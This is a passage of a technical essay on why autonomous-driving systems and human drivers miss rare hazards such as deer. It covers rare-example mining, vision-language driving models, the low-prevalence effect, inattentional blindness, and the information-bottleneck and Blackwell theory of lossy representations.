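Even when the recordings contain a rare hazard, training may make poor use of it, partly because rare classes have little weight in the average loss. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives noise as a second reason.

At each step, training uses a sample of examples to estimate how to change the network's weights. Liu and Feng assume that only a share ρ of the examples, the critical ones, contribute anything on average to making the car safer. The ordinary examples still add random variation to the estimate. If critical and ordinary examples vary equally, leaving out the ordinary ones reduces the variance of the estimate to at most ρ times what it was. With one critical example in a million, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

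A rough calculation suggests that training needs far less recorded data if it ignores the ordinary examples. Suppose a fraction ρ of examples are critical, and the average contribution of a critical example is about as large as the random variation in a single example. The useful signal then becomes as large as the noise after about 1/ρ² recorded examples if training uses all of them, but after about 2/ρ if it ignores the ordinary ones. If one example in 1,000 is critical, that is about a million recorded examples compared with about 2,000.

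The assumption is extreme, since a network also learns useful things from ordinary traffic. But it gives a good reason to look for the critical examples and train on them more heavily. Liu and Feng point out that training needs near misses as well as crashes, to compare what worked with what failed.

### Searching the fleet's recordings

Waymo researchers tested a way of finding rare examples automatically. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, trained a lidar detector on a tenth of the labelled scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset and treated the rest as unlabelled. The fullest version of their method has five steps:

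1. The detector runs on the unlabelled scenes, and the software saves a list of numbers from its internal layers for each object it detects.
2. A second network estimates how common such lists are. If few other objects have similar numbers, the object counts as rare.
3. The software discards distant objects and those with few laser points. They are hard to recognise because the lidar measures so little of them, and more examples wouldn't change that.
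4. People label the rarest of the remaining objects, and an automatic labeller does the rest.
5. The researchers retrain the detector on all the scenes.

Vehicles more than 7 metres long stood in for rare objects. They made up 2.6% of a random selection but 32% of the objects this method selected. The detector needed people to label only 16% of the data to match one trained entirely on human labels, for both large and ordinary vehicles. But even the fully human-labelled detector had an average precision of 60% on large vehicles, compared with 90% on ordinary ones.

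This method saves a great deal of labelling, but it can find only objects that the detector already detects. It can give a rarity score to an oddly shaped trailer that the detector has boxed, but it misses a deer that the detector treats as background. Text search doesn't have this limitation, though it performed poorly on the rare classes in SearchAD.

More recent searches combine several methods. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of difficult scenes. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, hand-written rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original distance. The dataset has 4,021 clips in 11 categories. One category, "Foreign Object Debris", groups animals on the road with furniture, broken glass and flooded roads, so even a score for that category would not show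 how well a system handles deer.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips from the test cars of Motional, a robotaxi developer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated more than 100,000 candidate clips for difficulty, and human experts checked those that scored at least 5 out of 10. A clip qualifies only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking.

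That rule excludes events that are unusual but harmless, along with some of the most useful failures. If a car passes a deer without detecting it and the deer stays where it is, the car's behaviour doesn't change and the clip doesn't qualify.

### Rebuilding and inventing rare scenes

Engineers can also create the scenes they lack. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them from ordinary dashcam videos, which cover many more places than company fleets do. In video from a single moving camera, a small scene nearby can look the same as a large one farther away, so the software finds the true scale by matching the video with street-level photographs that have known GPS positions. It then estimates depth, tracks the objects and places everything in a simulator.

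As a check, the simulator replays the original drive. The real driver had no accident, so a collision in the replay probably means there is an error in the reconstruction or the map.

Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt 4,244 roadwork scenes from 17 US cities. Fine-tuning a driving network on most of them reduced its sideways errors on the rest by 65%. In a separate test, where planners controlled the simulated car, three planners trained on ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, while one that followed hand-written rules scored 53 and a hybrid scored 58.

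The 65% improvement is encouraging because the test used real video. But the network only predicted a path, so its mistakes had no consequences, and the test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how a real car would drive through roadworks in another city.

Computer-generated objects have so far transferred less well to real scenes, judging by NVIDIA's debris detector, which needed real images as well as synthetic debris to score highly.

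Newer generators make far more realistic scenes. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model (a network that generates whole scenes) based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples included an elephant on the road. The announcement included no comparison of driving software trained with and without such scenes. A convincing test would make that comparison on recordings of real animals that neither the driving software nor the generator had trained on.

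A generated deer also moves the way the generator has learned that deer move. If most deer in its training videos were grazing, it may produce too few that bolt. And engineers have to ask for a deer or an elephant, so generated scenes mainly cover hazards that somebody has already thought of.

*UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, builds video generation into the driving network. One part plans a path, and another generates the video the car's camera should record along it. The network can therefore learn from unlabelled driving videos, including videos of unusual events.

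### Networks that have already seen deer

Deer are rare in driving recordings but common on the web. A vision-language model learns first from huge collections of web images and text, and engineers can then fine-tune it to drive. Because the model has already learned what a deer looks like, it needs driving data only to learn how to respond to one.

How well such a model recognises an object depends on how often the object appeared in those collections. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) found that accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. These models should therefore recognise deer more reliably than cassowaries, which appear in fewer training examples.

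The models in that study are now old. Huang and colleagues tested newer ones with more than 16,000 questions about driving scenes, and these are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about where things are | 69.2 | 41.2 | 92.0 |
| Distance to an object | 14.4 | 10.0 | 74.9 |
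| Speed of an object | 16.1 | 14.5 | 31.5 |
| Path of an object over 5 seconds, to within 1 metre on average | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training on web data alone gave the models a fair idea of the scene but almost no ability to measure it. Fine-tuning fixed much of this, but not the forecasting of where an object will go, which a car needs when a deer is beside the lane. Even when forecasts with an average error of up to 5 metres counted as correct, the best fine-tuned model was right only 18.5% of the time. The models had to write out the path as text, so a network designed for forecasting might do much better.

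### Do they drive better?

Xu and colleagues' dataset allows a rough comparison between driving networks with and without a language model. For each scene, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. If a network's path stays close to one of these, it gets the same rating. The score falls the farther the network's path strays, to a minimum of 4.

| System | Uses a language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
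| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

The best system, Poutine, uses a language model, but its lead is small, and the systems ranked below it are a mix of those with and without one. Waymo's baseline, a version of Gemini with simple fine-tuning, scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight image network. Poutine's lead may also be due to its training, in which its developers used the benchmark's score as a reward.

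In a more controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues trained several copies of one vision-language driving network, nuVLA, on the same clips. Some copies also learned to describe the scene, explain the driver's decision and judge what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Learning all three tasks raised the planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100. Repeating the training with different random starting points gave nearly the same result.

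This score is weak evidence of how well the model handles deer. The dataset has a category for animals on the road, but Huang and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. Their collision check also ignores objects in the ambiguous class "other". If the labelling software had put a deer in that class, a plan to drive straight through the deer would lose no points for the collision.

### Explanations take time

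Some vision-language models write out their reasoning before choosing a path. In nuVLA, this made planning much slower without improving it. A version that wrote out its reasoning took 1.7 seconds per plan and scored 70.2, while a comparable version that trained on explanations but didn't write out its reasoning took 0.2 seconds and scored 70.9. The car in the opening example has 1.4 seconds before it must brake for the deer, which is less time than the slower version takes to produce one plan.

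NVIDIA has made written reasoning much faster. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), its Alpamayo family includes three open models, a simulator and driving datasets. In the *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) design, a vision-language model writes a short explanation that connects something in the scene with a decision, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then turns this into a path for the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels about 2.5 metres.

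On difficult recorded scenes, the network proposed six paths, and the closest was on average 0.87 metres from the path the car actually took, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without explanations. In 75 simulated scenes, the share where the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. NVIDIA chose these scenes for their dense traffic, so they are a poor test of how the network would handle a single deer on an empty road.

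The explanations do not always match what the car does. An explanation might be that the car is slowing down for a deer, even though the car then keeps its speed. When NVIDIA rewarded the network only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching the path raised that share to 85%.

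The latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA reports an average error of 0.91 metres on 1,434 difficult samples, again for the best of six paths, but this figure can't be compared with the earlier one because the tests differ. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* says the models are meant mainly to train smaller networks that run in the car. A smaller network has less room for rare features, so it may lose some of what the large one learned about animals, especially if few animals appear in the scenes used to train it.

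### Does the long tail shrink, or move?

Supporters of language-trained models expect the models' broad knowledge to make unfamiliar hazards familiar. NVIDIA argues that to handle rare situations, a car must reason about cause and effect as well as detect objects and predict their motion. Koopman's argument implies that cars would then have trouble with rarer combinations of familiar things.

Combinations of conditions quickly become rare. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a deer, one in 20 involves something half hidden, and one in 50 happens at night in heavy rain. If these are independent, a half-hidden deer at night in heavy rain turns up once in 100 million encounters.

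But a network may not need an example of that combination, because deer, poor visibility and rain are each a reason to slow down, and together they are a stronger one. With the construction worker's stop sign, the combination changes what the car should do, so knowing the parts is not enough. Broad pretraining should therefore help more with the half-hidden deer than with the sign.

The results so far partly support both sides. Huang and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on their clips without training it on them. It avoided collisions about as well as two planners that had trained on the clips but had no language model, which suggests that some of its ability carries over to new places. Its overall score was lower (50.5, compared with 55.7 and 57.9), mainly because its paths were less like the recorded ones.

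Training on one kind of rare scene may also help with others. When Huang and colleagues removed more than half of the roadworks clips from the training data, a model's accuracy at locating objects in other scenes fell from 46% to 33%. However, they didn't replace the clips, so the drop may have come from having less training data overall.

The small differences on Waymo's dataset support Koopman's view, since they suggest that web knowledge has not yet made difficult scenes easy. Koopman also cites a news report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, even though school buses are familiar objects. Koopman speculates that bad behaviors are hard to remove from networks trained end to end.

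These comparisons do not settle the question, because none tests the same network with and without web pretraining. A better experiment would train both versions on driving data that leaves out certain combinations, such as animals at night, and then test them on those combinations.

In the meantime, robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants, people who advise a car when its confidence is low. Koopman considers them essential to safety, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That can be fast enough for a car stopped in front of a fallen tree, but it is far too slow when a deer is about to leap into the road.

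## Do human drivers also miss what they rarely see?

Driver assistance systems rely on the driver to notice what the software misses. If people also tend to miss things they rarely see, a deer that is hard for the software to detect may be hard for the driver to notice too.

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

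Professionals are also more likely to miss what they rarely see. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

People also seem to keep track of how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. This looks much like a detector's trouble with rare objects, although some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

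Some of these misses may be mistaken key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools when tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of the displays. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many had evidently seen the tool just after pressing the key for "no tool".

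### A third of a second of dashcam video

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested the effect using real road scenes. Licensed drivers watched 333-millisecond dashcam clips and reported whether each showed a hazard that required a response, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Each driver did one session in which hazards were rare and another in which they were more common. In most versions of the experiment, the screen showed "correct" or "incorrect" after every answer.

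| Version | Share of clips with a hazard | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 4% or 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| Drivers could correct their answers | 4% or 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Feedback only after a miss | 4% or 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| No feedback after answers | 4% or 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Feedback, with even rarer hazards | 1% or 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

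The second row shows that hasty key presses can't explain most of the effect on the road. The last row is less precise, because each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session. Half the drivers in that version had read a warning about the effect and an instruction to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

Signal detection theory can separate two possible reasons for the misses. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a hazard, and that the viewer reports one when the evidence passes a threshold. If *H* is the share of hazards reported and *F* is the share of safe clips wrongly reported as hazards, then

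$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the viewer tells hazards from safe clips, and *c* measures how much evidence the viewer demands. In the first version, making hazards rare raised *c* from 0.24 to 0.99, while *d′* did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53). The drivers could tell hazards from safe clips as well as before, but they had become less willing to report one.

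A stricter threshold for rare hazards makes sense if all errors count equally. The session with rare hazards had 20 hazards in 500 clips, and the average driver missed about 8 of them and raised 7 false alarms. With the error rates from the other session, the same driver would have missed about 4 and raised 41 false alarms. The stricter threshold avoided about 35 false alarms but led to about four more missed hazards. On a real road, that is a good trade only if missing a hazard is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Designers of automatic emergency braking face the same trade-off when they set a braking threshold.

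On real roads, nobody tells drivers after each glance whether they were right, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves feedback, for example by noticing that they braked for nothing. Most of that feedback is about false alarms, so it could teach drivers to respond less.

Obvious danger seems to give some protection against the effect of rarity. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings of the clips by 48 other drivers. With feedback after every answer, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even the most dangerous hazards were at least twice as likely to be missed when hazards were rare. When drivers could correct their answers, however, the increase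 for the most dangerous quarter was only 6 points and not statistically significant. The results don't separate animals from other hazards.

### Gorillas and motorcycles

People also miss things they aren't looking for, even things that are easy to see. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds, and 46% of the viewers didn't notice.

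What viewers were attending to strongly affected whether they noticed the unexpected figure. The black gorilla caught the attention of 58% of viewers counting passes by the team in black, compared with 27% of those following the team in white. In an earlier version of the experiment, viewers without a task always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

Experts also miss things they don't expect to see. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, which are small, white and round. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and most of those had looked straight at it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts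 filter out what doesn't matter for the comparison.

Such filtering can cause a collision on the road. An attentional set is a readiness to notice things with particular features, such as a colour. Steven Most and Robert Astur tested its effect on 56 people in a driving simulator, as Jarrett (2007) describes in *How your mindset can cause a traffic accident*. At each crossroads, the drivers followed either the blue arrow or the yellow one, as instructed. At the tenth, a blue or yellow motorcycle swerved into their path. Of the drivers following arrows of the other colour, 36% hit it, compared with 7% of those following arrows that matched it. The drivers in the mismatched group also braked 186 milliseconds later, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 2.6 metres. Each group had 28 drivers, so the percentages represent 10 collisions and 2, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

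The closest human parallel to a deer standing beside the lane comes from a study by Pammer and colleagues. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. When the photograph showed a child running towards the road, 10% didn't report the child. When it showed an adult or a child standing near the road, more than half didn't report the person, even though they were supposed to be looking for danger.

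### Crashes after a careful look

Crash investigators have long known of drivers who say they looked but didn't see what they hit. In the United Kingdom, the most common type of motorcycle crash happens when another driver pulls out of a side road into the motorcycle's path, according to *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*. These drivers typically say they checked carefully. Their accounts are weak evidence by themselves, because a driver who has caused a crash has good reason to claim to have looked.

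Experiments support the idea that drivers miss what they rarely see. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Motorcycles Are Missed Because Drivers Aren’t Looking for Them*, 65% of participants missed a motorcycle, while 31% missed a taxi in the same position. A motorcycle is also smaller than a taxi, so expectation may not explain the whole difference. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) avoided this problem by varying how often buses and motorcycles appeared in a driving simulator, and found that drivers were slower to detect whichever was rare.

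Some drivers may see a motorcycle and then forget it. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* describes simulator studies in which drivers looked at an approaching motorcycle, pulled out in front of it and then failed to report it. The error depended on where they looked afterwards, not on how long they had looked at the motorcycle. A car's tracking software can fail in a similar way, as Uber's did in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

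### How far the comparison goes

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) explains most of these errors with one model. The eyes rest on each spot for about a quarter of a second, long enough to identify perhaps a dozen objects at most. For each object selected, the brain gathers evidence until the evidence for some identity reaches a threshold, or it gives up and moves on. The threshold is higher for unlikely identities, which prevents many false alarms but also makes it easier to miss a pedestrian in an unexpected place. When targets are rare, people also end the whole search sooner.

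A trained network can also require too much evidence to detect rare objects, as in the earlier example of the blurred shape at dusk. Engineers can correct this by lowering the detection threshold for deer.

But lowering the threshold can't fix all of a network's problems with rare classes. Detectors' low scores on rare nuScenes classes depend on how they rank their boxes, so moving the threshold doesn't change them. Rarity alone lowers these scores somewhat, because the same number of false boxes is set against fewer correct ones. Still, networks often confuse rare objects with common ones, whereas the drivers watching dashcam clips told hazards from safe scenes just as well when hazards were rare.

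A network may also have no category for the object. A driver who overlooks a deer still knows what a deer is and may see it if a passenger shouts, but no such prompt can help a closed-set classifier that has no class for deer. Inattentional blindness also usually ends when the task that caused it ends, while a detector that has learned to treat deer as background will keep doing so until engineers retrain it.

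People also need very few examples. A driver who has never met a moose can tell that it is a large animal and might bolt, because most of what people know about animals comes from outside driving. The driver may be wrong about the details but has a reason to slow down that the label "other" doesn't provide. This background knowledge helps only if the driver notices the moose. Vision-language models may give cars some of the same knowledge.

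A closer parallel may be that both people and networks can register an object without reporting it. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer research that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen an unexpected object. A network's hidden layers can respond to a deer that doesn't appear in its output. It isn't known how much such unreported information affects what people do. Wolfe and colleagues ask whether someone would walk around a gorilla they could not report seeing.

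What human drivers miss also varies from person to person and from moment to moment, so a second driver may well see a deer that the first one missed. Cars running the same software have the same weaknesses, so a whole fleet may miss deer in the same conditions. But one update can fix the whole fleet, while warning drivers about the low-prevalence effect didn't help them.

### No head-to-head test yet

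No published study appears to have compared human drivers and driving software on the same unexpected road objects. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) covers only software. It attributes existing models' difficulty with unfamiliar hazards to their reliance on predefined categories and proposes using language models to find and describe such hazards.

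In the nearest comparison, *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with no training on eye movements prioritise much the same parts of a scene as people do when searching for something, even if it isn't there. This could help a car watch the places where hazards tend to appear, though the method still needs testing on moving scenes. A model that searches like a person might also neglect the places where people don't expect hazards.

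The dashcam clips that Kosovicheva and colleagues used are publicly available, so researchers could run a driving network on them and compare it directly with human drivers. Calculating *d′* and *c* for the network could show whether it misses animals because it can't distinguish them from harmless objects or because its threshold is too high.

### Two observers in one car

With driver assistance, a deer goes unnoticed only if both the driver and the software miss it. Suppose the driver misses 40% of deer and the software misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 20% of deer go unnoticed. If dusk and vegetation make the same deer hard for both to detect, up to 40% could go unnoticed.

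If the software handles most deer correctly, the driver has to step in even less often than deer appear, and people are most likely to miss rare events. Wolfe and colleagues warn that people tend to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms and may lose their own skills if the system is very reliable.

People may respond slowly even after a correct warning. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning as a hazard appeared responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard. In a second experiment, where only half of the clips contained one, participants took 1.67 seconds after a correct warning. The experiments also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole delay. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 35 metres in the extra time, which is as far as the car in the opening example can travel before it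 must brake for the deer.

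## Must a representation built for a task lose something that matters?

An uncompressed colour image of 960 by 544 pixels takes about 12.5 million bits, while the box and class label a detector passes on fit into fewer than 100. The detector discards mostly information that is useless for driving, such as the shapes of the clouds, but it also discards the deer's raised head. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied whether one can reduce information for a purpose without losing something that later turns out to matter.

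### Keeping only what a task needs

Let *X* be the input, such as a camera image, *Z* the representation that the software computes from it, and *Y* whatever the task requires the car to predict. The representation is sufficient if *X* adds nothing about *Y* to what *Z* already provides:

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid z)$$

A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient one. It then contains only the distinctions necessary for the task.

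Suppose a road has only four kinds of object, all equally common: deer and mailboxes beside the lane, and tyres and rocks in it. Identifying an object's kind takes two bits. If the task is to tell whether something blocks the lane now, one bit is enough, and the minimal sufficient representation merges deer with mailboxes and tyres with rocks. If the task is to tell whether something will block the lane in two seconds, that representation is no longer sufficient, because it doesn't distinguish a deer, which may leap into the lane, from a mailbox.

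*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) starts from a fixed list of possible states of the world. It shows that the input can be reduced to one number per state without making any decision about those states worse. Each number is the probability of that state given the input, if all states were equally likely beforehand. With 20 states, 20 numbers can replace the 12.5 million bits. But if "animal about to leap" is not among the 20, all the numbers can be correct and still not help predict a leap.

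An exact reduction may not shrink the input much. With finitely many possible inputs, an exact minimal sufficient statistic always exists, although *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, claims that most distributions have none. Software can build one by merging all inputs that imply the same probabilities for *Y*. But two photographs rarely imply exactly the same probabilities, so this may merge almost nothing, and a practical system has to accept some loss.

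### The information bottleneck

A standard way to decide how much loss to accept comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They choose the representation that makes this total as small as possible:

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much information the representation contains about the input, and the second how much it contains about *Y*. β sets how many extra bits about the input the representation may store for each extra bit about *Y*. When β is zero, every input gets the same code. As β grows, the codes become more detailed.

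Tishby and colleagues use speech as an example. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording but keeps all the words, so it works well if *Y* is the text. It works poorly if *Y* is the speaker's identity, because different features of the recording are then relevant.

The best representation assigns codes according to

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, e^{-\beta D}$$

where *D* measures how much the predictions about *Y* based on the code differ from those based on the full input. How the inputs look plays no part. A deer and a mailbox share a code if they imply the same thing about *Y*, and two photographs of deer get different codes if they don't. An older approach, rate-distortion theory, requires an engineer to specify beforehand how bad each kind of error is, which amounts to choosing the features by hand. The bottleneck derives *D* from the data instead, but somebody still has to choose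 *Y*.

### Why a distinction can appear suddenly

Suppose that deer and mailboxes are equally common beside the road, that a deer enters the lane 10% of the time, and that a mailbox never does. Telling them apart takes one bit per object and provides only 0.052 bits of information about whether the object will enter the lane. Separating them completely is therefore better than merging them only if β exceeds about 19. If deer entered the lane half the time, the distinction would provide 0.31 bits, and β would only need to exceed about 3.2.

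If deer are rarer in this example, with one per 1,000 mailboxes, the figure falls from 19 to about 11, because a distinction that is rarely needed takes up few bits on average.

Tishby and colleagues note that as β rises, groups in the representation split into finer groups at critical values. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, worked out that a split happens when β is just high enough for at least one small step towards separating two groups to improve the total. They tested the theory on pictures of four handwritten digits, each with a different amount of error in its labels. As β rose, the networks learned the digits one after another, from the cleanest labels to the noisiest.

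Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied the first of these transitions, below which the best representation stores nothing at all. They proved that β must always exceed 1, since a representation can't reveal more bits about *Y* than it stores about *X*. They also derived a value that is always high enough. For any group Ω of inputs, it is

$$\beta_0(\Omega) = \frac{\dfrac{1}{p(\Omega)} - 1}{\displaystyle\sum_y \dfrac{p(y \mid \Omega)^2}{p(y)} - 1}$$

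If Ω is the set of all deer pictures, and all of those pictures and no others are labelled "deer", the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and its value is exactly 1. Rarity cancels out, so a cleanly labelled class that makes up one in 100,000 examples has the same threshold as a class that makes up half of them.

Label errors change this. In an experiment with the digits 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, and their networks did no better than guessing until β reached 3.25. The formula gives 2.8. The difference may arise because the networks only approximate the bottleneck.

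Labeling errors can also hurt a rare class more than a common one. Suppose annotators wrongly label one in 1,000 non-deer objects "deer". If deer are one object in 100,000, a feature that marks exactly the deer justifies the bits it uses only when β exceeds about 1.8. For a class that makes up 10% of objects, the same error rate raises the threshold only to 1.02.

Engineers don't usually train car detectors with this objective, so the critical values don't apply to them. But the reason for the threshold still applies, because any method that penalises complexity can leave two things merged when separating them would increase the penalty more than it would improve performance on the task.

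### Deer against vans

Whether the deer loses out to commoner things depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose a designer can afford one more distinction and has to choose between two:

- Deer make up 0.00001 of all objects, and recognising one saves 1,000 units of harm.
- Vehicles make up 0.6 of all objects, and half of them are vans. Telling a van from the other vehicles saves 0.1 units.

If the number of labels is fixed, the designer should compare each label's average saving per object, which is probability times saving. The van label's average saving is three times as large.

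If the limit is on the average number of bits, the cost matters too. Splitting vehicles into two equal halves takes one bit for each vehicle, or 0.6 bits per object on average. Marking whether each object is a deer takes

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.00018 \text{ bits}$$

with *p* = 0.00001. An efficient code uses a long message for a deer, about 17 bits, but sends it only once in 100,000 objects, and the message "not a deer" costs almost nothing.

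| | Deer label | Van label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| Saving each time | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Average saving per object | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average bits per object | 0.00018 | 0.6 |
| Saving per bit | about 55 | 0.05 |

Per bit, the deer label saves about 1,100 times as much as the van label. Recognising a deer would have to save more than 3,000 units for its label to be the better choice when the number of labels is fixed, but only more than 0.9 units when the limit is on bits.

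Real networks fall between the two cases. An output layer has a fixed list of classes and needs a place for each one, whether or not it ever comes up. Hidden layers are closer to the second case, because rarely active features can share space through superposition. They are still less efficient than an ideal code, which saves bits over the long run by encoding many objects together.

The comparison also includes harm, which the ordinary bottleneck leaves out. With clean labels, each bit used on deer or on vans gives exactly one bit of information about the label, so the two distinctions score the same by that measure. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a link between the bottleneck and coding under logarithmic loss, the same kind of penalty as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise. Neither the bottleneck nor this kind of loss has a term for the consequences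 of a collision.

Both calculations assume that the designer knows the probabilities. Tishby and colleagues make the same assumption and set aside the problem of estimating them from a sample. A sample of 100,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing no deer, and no objective can preserve a distinction that never appears in the data.

A fixed list of labels, a loss function that doesn't account for harm, or a shortage of examples can force a representation to lose the distinction between a deer and other obstacles, but rarity alone does not. Engineers can change each of the first three, though each change has drawbacks.

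### What Blackwell's theorem guarantees

The deer and van calculations compare representations for known decisions. Blackwell's theorem covers all possible decisions at once. It compares two sources of information about the state of the world. The second is a garbling of the first if somebody could produce its signals from those of the first, by merging them or adding random noise, without looking at the world again. If there are finitely many states and signals, two statements are equivalent:

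- The second source is a garbling of the first.
- For every decision, every set of payoffs and every set of prior probabilities, the best use of the first source does at least as well on average as the best use of the second.

The first statement easily implies the second, since anyone who has the better source can garble it and then decide as if they had the worse one. The converse is much harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell proved it for two possible states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

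A representation is a garbling of its input, so it can never support better decisions than the input does. If the input is not also a garbling of the representation, the representation is strictly less informative and does worse in at least one decision problem.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof that if the full input allows behavior that a representation doesn't, the input does better in some decision problem. Each way of using a source gives a table of the probability of each action in each state. The tables that the representation allows form a convex set, one with no dents. If the full input allows a table outside that set, a flat surface can separate the table from the set. The numbers that define the surface can be used as the payoffs of a decision problem in which the full input does better.

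Suppose a planner encounters deer and mailboxes equally often. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1, and failing to slow down carries a penalty of 100 if a deer enters the lane, as one in ten does. A planner that can tell deer from mailboxes slows only for deer, for an average penalty of 0.5. If the representation merges them, the best policy is to slow for both, which raises the average penalty to 1. But merging adds no penalty if the planner only ever has to stop for things already in the lane.

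The theorem doesn't show that a car will ever face a decision for which the missing information matters. For example, a representation that omits the number of leaves in the ditch does worse in a bet on whether that number is odd, but no car will have to make that bet. The 1953 paper also introduces a weaker comparison that covers only *k*-decision problems, which have a limited number of actions. This is closer to a car's situation, since a car can do little except steer, brake and accelerate.

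The theorem also does not rank every pair of representations. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ranking as a partial order. For example, a representation with a deer label and one with a van label cannot be ranked against each other, because each is better for some decisions.

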